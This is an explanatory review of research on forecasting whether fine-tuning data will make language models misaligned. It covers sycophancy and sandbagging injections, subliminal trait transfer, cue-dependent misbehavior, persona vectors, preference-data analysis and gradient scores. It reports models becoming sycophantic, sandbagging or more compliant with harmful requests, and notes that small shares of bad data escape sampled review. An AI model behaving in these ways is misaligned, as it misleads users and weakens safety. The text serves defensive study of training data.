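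The only mixtures in the test set were UltraChat with injected sycophancy, and the researchers tried them on some of the five test models. The forecaster's Brier score hardly changed as the injected share rose from 0% to 50%. But misbehavior emerged only slightly more often over that range, so a forecaster that did not use the share might have scored about as well.

Smaller shares would also be harder to notice. If ten of 1,000 examples are bad, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 35% of the time. In the *DATE-LM* experiments, 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 chats were enough to raise compliance with harmful requests. A random sample of 200 from those sets would contain only one or two unsafe examples on average, and none 14% to 26% of the time. The agent can also search for particular words, but it first has to know which ones.

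The forecast also predicts only whether misbehavior will emerge, not how much it will rise. A rise of one percentage point and a rise of 50 can both count as emergence. Excluding the factual datasets, about 15% of the cases that counted as emergence involved a rise of less than one point. A developer could request forecasts for several shares of undesirable data and see where the probability of emergence climbs, but wouldn't learn how high the rate of misbehavior would go.

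The developer also would not learn that some data makes the model safer, because the benchmark puts improvements in the same category as no change. It could not reveal a benefit like the one from 4chan text in the OLMo-1B pretraining sweep.

The benchmark also misses misbehavior that depends on a cue. If a model answers ordinary multiple-choice questions well but misbehaves when asked for a Python string, the benchmark would record that the failure didn't emerge. A forecaster fitted to such records learns to predict only the failures that ordinary questions reveal.

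### Using forecasts to filter data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean datasets. Their procedure forecasts the risk of each failure and identifies the patterns responsible. Given this information, a language model then reads each example and removes any that show the predicted behavior. The procedure repeats until no forecast exceeds the level for harmless data.

The forecasts helped the language model find bad examples. In a test set that was half harmless, a quarter sycophantic and a quarter sandbagging, it found only 21% of the sandbagging examples with the forecasts and 2% without them. Part of that gap came from the wording of the prompt, since the model found 9% without forecasts when the prompt was more neutral.

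The researchers then filtered 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's check on fine-tuning data, and removed 244 of them. The table shows the average rise in misaligned multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning, in percentage points. The average covers 15 failure modes and counts any improvement as zero.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-guided filtering | 244 removed at random |
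|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, but for GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random reduced it more. Most of the differences are tiny, and some may be due to chance, because the error bars reflect variation between test questions and not between training runs. A fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, showed almost no misalignment under any of the three treatments.

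Forecast-guided filtering helped more when the dataset contained more undesirable data. When sycophantic business advice made up 10% of the data, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron-3 Super.

It was unclear whether any of this carries over to conversation. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model holds a long simulated conversation with the tested model and another rates how concerning the tested model's behavior was, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered conversations and 2.91 after forecast-guided filtering. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. In shorter, ten-turn conversations, the filtered model did no better than the unfiltered one.

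### Traits with no visible content

A forecaster that reads text needs to find some sign of a trait in the text to predict it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. For example, researchers tell a model that it loves pandas and have it continue lists of numbers, and it continues 195, 323, 338 with 343, 358, 373. Another model trained on such lists may then name the panda as its favorite animal more often.

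In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of finding such traits by reading the data. Their four datasets carried preferences for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. One method searched for related keywords. The other had GPT-4o read the examples, after giving it a warning that traits can pass through subtle patterns and a list of signs to look for. Neither method found anything in any of the datasets.

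Nobody seems to have run the AlignmentForecastBench forecaster on data of this kind. The forecaster uses newer models than GPT-4o to read the data, but if they also detected nothing, its forecast would be based only on how common the failure is in general and how the model behaved earlier. Neither depends on the dataset, so the forecaster could not tell these datasets from harmless ones.

A reader can see all the relevant content in a dataset and still misjudge how it will affect a model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unpopular aesthetic tastes, which contain nothing a safety reviewer would object to, and the model still gave some misaligned answers. For data like this, a forecaster would need to know how a model responds to the text as well as what the text says.

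### Simulating training with averaged activations

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that uses the model's own response to the data. They call the forecasting task Data2Behavior.

First, they run each training example through the untrained model and record its hidden state, the activations at a given layer, at the last token. Then they average these over all *n* examples:

*h* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*

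Next, they ask the untrained model test questions, such as which animal is its favorite. While it answers, they add a multiple of the average to its activations at every layer:

new activation = old activation + *c* × *h*

The coefficient *c* sets the strength. The rate at which the altered model names the panda is the forecast of what it will do after training.

The table compares forecasts for the model Qwen3-14B with what happened after fine-tuning.

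| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast correctly predicted a rise but missed most of it, and the New York forecast got the direction of change wrong. For another model, Qwen2.5-32B, the panda forecast was 23.2% and the outcome was 63.4%.

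The New York result shows that an averaged hidden state can't capture every effect of training. Fine-tuning on the comparison data, which had no hidden preference, also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%. So something about this kind of fine-tuning nearly eliminated the original preference whether or not the data favored the city, and the simulation didn't predict this drop.

The choice of coefficient weakens the results further. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and chose the one that produced the strongest trait while keeping the model's writing coherent. Because a coefficient of zero leaves the model unchanged, choosing the strongest result almost never produces a forecast that the trait will decline. The best value also varied between models and tasks. A fairer test would choose the coefficient on some datasets and use it to forecast the results for others.

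Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The untrained model did so 40.75% of the time.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

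All four forecasts correctly predicted a rise, but their average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for assuming that training would change nothing.

The test with safety topics also raises doubts about what the method measures. Adding the average to the activations raised the unsafe rate to between 43% and 47%, but subtracting it also raised the rate, to between 46% and 48%. If the average captured the direction in which training moves the model, subtracting it should have lowered the rate. Perhaps any disturbance of this size weakens the model's refusals. The results were closer to what the method predicts for instructions on other topics, where adding the average raised the unsafe rate and subtracting it mostly didn't.

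The method took about 450 seconds to make a forecast for Qwen3-14B on one A100 chip, while fine-tuning took 1,708 to 2,519 seconds. It also needs very little data. With a coefficient of 1, the forecast was 15.6% when averaging four Reagan examples and 16.6% when averaging 256.

Four examples were enough because every example in the dataset carried the trait. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed datasets would be harder, and leave them for later work. The formula shows why. If a share *s* of the examples carries a trait, the average is

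*h* = *h*(clean) + *s* × [*h*(trait) − *h*(clean)]

At a 1% share, the trait's contribution to the average is a hundredth of its full size. A larger coefficient can't make up for this, because it enlarges the clean data's contribution by the same factor. With the Reagan data, the model's answers were already deteriorating at a coefficient of 3.

### Projecting data onto persona vectors

A more selective method screens for one trait at a time. In 2025, Runjin Chen and several colleagues proposed that developers screen training data with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers find a vector much as Goodfire built its probe, by comparing the model's average activations on answers that show the trait with those on answers that don't.

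A vector *v* then gives each training example a score, nearly the same one that Kowal and colleagues used to rank individual examples:

score = (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) · *v* / |*v*|

The average score over a whole dataset forecasts how far training will push the model toward the trait. Unlike the average in Data2Behavior, it subtracts a baseline computed on the responses the model would have generated anyway, so ordinary features of the text mostly cancel out.

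Forecasting this way requires the direction to exist before fine-tuning, and there is good evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished assistant.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such directions matter during fine-tuning. Nadaf compared Qwen2.5-14B's activations on identical text under two system prompts, one describing the text's author as reckless and the other as careful. The difference gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across medicine, finance, sports and code. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But removing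 the shared directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was training on, so they may carry the ability to play a bad character as well as the tendency to misbehave.

A dataset's average projection score changes linearly with its share of bad data, so 5% bad data moves the score 5% of the way from the clean score to the fully bad one. But in the small study of Llama models trained on medical advice, 5% bad advice moved the activations 28% as far as 100% did. If movement along a trait follows the same pattern, projection would greatly underestimate the effect of a small share on the model's activations. Because the score changes linearly, it would also miss any threshold in behavior.

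A single vector may not suit every dataset either. Li and colleagues compared bad advice with the same content written as code, and extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. The directions were very similar when the datasets shared an advice or chat format, but their similarity was low and sometimes negative when the formats differed. A forecaster who uses one vector for "misaligned" could therefore underestimate a dataset's risk because of its format.

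One general vector would also hide the differences Domingues and colleagues found between failures, so a developer would need a separate forecast for each behavior of concern.

### Forecasts from preference data

DPO data makes forecasting easier because each pair of preferred and rejected answers shows what training will reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of answers in the Dolci preference data. They grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder into clusters that stand for concepts such as refusal or religious teaching.

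They grouped the pairs by content. For each group, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same measure for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. A large positive result predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (an R² of 0.9). A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%.

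This was an easier test than forecasting emergent misalignment. The researchers took the test prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same autoencoder, so the result mainly shows that DPO teaches the differences present in its pairs. The figures also come from one model and one dataset.

Even so, the method showed that some pairs in widely used data rewarded answers to unsafe requests. Llama and OLMo models with up to 70 billion parameters did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO training on the data.

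Bhalla and colleagues also looked at much rarer data than the other forecasting studies did. The groups in their second version often made up only about 0.1% of the dataset. The researchers suggest that many groups were too rare to change the model noticeably, which would help explain the lower accuracy. But all four undesirable behaviors they chose to test increased after DPO, including flattery in answers to physics questions and invented links to sensitive resources. So a prediction about a very small group can be right, but a developer can't rely on it.

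In one of these cases, removing examples of questionable fan fiction from the DPO preference data didn't stop the behavior from increasing. The researchers found a much larger set of similar examples in the earlier SFT data, and suggest that other DPO examples strengthened what the model had already learned from that data. A forecast based on one stage's data can miss this kind of interaction.

In another experiment, they altered 5% of the data in both SFT and DPO to show a trait such as overconfidence. This was enough to produce each of the five traits they tried. They used the experiment to test ways of preventing a trait, so it doesn't show whether their predictions would have held at a 5% share.

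### A gradient score that misranks datasets

Nadaf tried to forecast misalignment from the first step of fine-tuning. For each of a set of test questions, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer and computed the margin

*M* = log(probability of the misaligned answer) − log(probability of the aligned answer)

The first training step on a dataset moves the parameters in a direction *u*. The score is the slope of the margin in that direction:

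score = ∇*M* · *u*

A positive score means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. The score resembles an influence function without the Hessian, applied to a whole batch of training data.

The score looked promising at first because the first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared.

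The score failed when Nadaf compared different kinds of data. Measured as a cosine, which ignores gradient length, it was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, so a developer who ranked datasets by this score would have rejected the harmless chat before the insecure code. Insecure code whose answers no longer matched the prompts scored higher than both, at 0.0316.

The models' behavior did not match the promising comparison either. After 375 training steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the teaching version. If there was a real difference, it was the opposite of the one forecast.

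The score did predict how much the margin would later move on each question, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because the margin on some questions moves easily under any fine-tuning. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions. Knowing which questions a model is likely to answer badly is useful for designing tests, but it doesn't show which dataset will cause the misbehavior.

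Nadaf's experiments used only a few datasets and one 14-billion-parameter model, in which insecure code caused little misalignment. They don't rule out a better gradient score, but they show that a score can pass a carefully matched comparison and still fail at the task a developer cares about.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the four methods whose forecasts researchers checked against trained models in these experiments.

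| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it predicts | Smallest nonzero share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The data, the model's answers and results from earlier fine-tuning | Reading a sample of the data and asking multiple-choice questions | Whether a given failure will emerge | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | The data and the model's activations | About 10% to 27% of the computing time for fine-tuning | The rate of a given behavior | 100% |
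| Bhalla and colleagues | Preference pairs and the model's activations | Training a sparse autoencoder and running it on the data | Which concepts will become more or less common | About 0.1%, for some groups of prompts |
| Nadaf | The data and the model's parameters | Gradients for a batch of training data and for each test question | The change in preference for misaligned answers | 100% |

Only the first method works for a customer fine-tuning a closed model such as GPT-4.1, because the others need access to the model's internals. It also takes little compute only because Chen and colleagues had already done the fine-tuning runs it relies on. They fitted the regression to 154 model-dataset combinations, and to forecast a new failure mode, a developer would need at least some new runs to learn how often it emerges.

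Data2Behavior is the only one of the four that is meant to predict the rate of a behavior, which a dose-response curve requires. But its worst errors were more than 70 percentage points, even when every example in the data carried the trait. Nobody seems to have forecast the rate of a misbehavior at several shares below 10% and then checked the forecasts by training.

No one appears to have compared text readers and activation methods on the same mixed datasets. A text reader can find a few plainly bad examples that would barely change the average activations. Those averages can reflect a faint pattern that runs through every example and that no reader would notice. A developer with access to the model's activations therefore has reason to use both, and shouldn't treat a clean result from either as proof that the data is safe.
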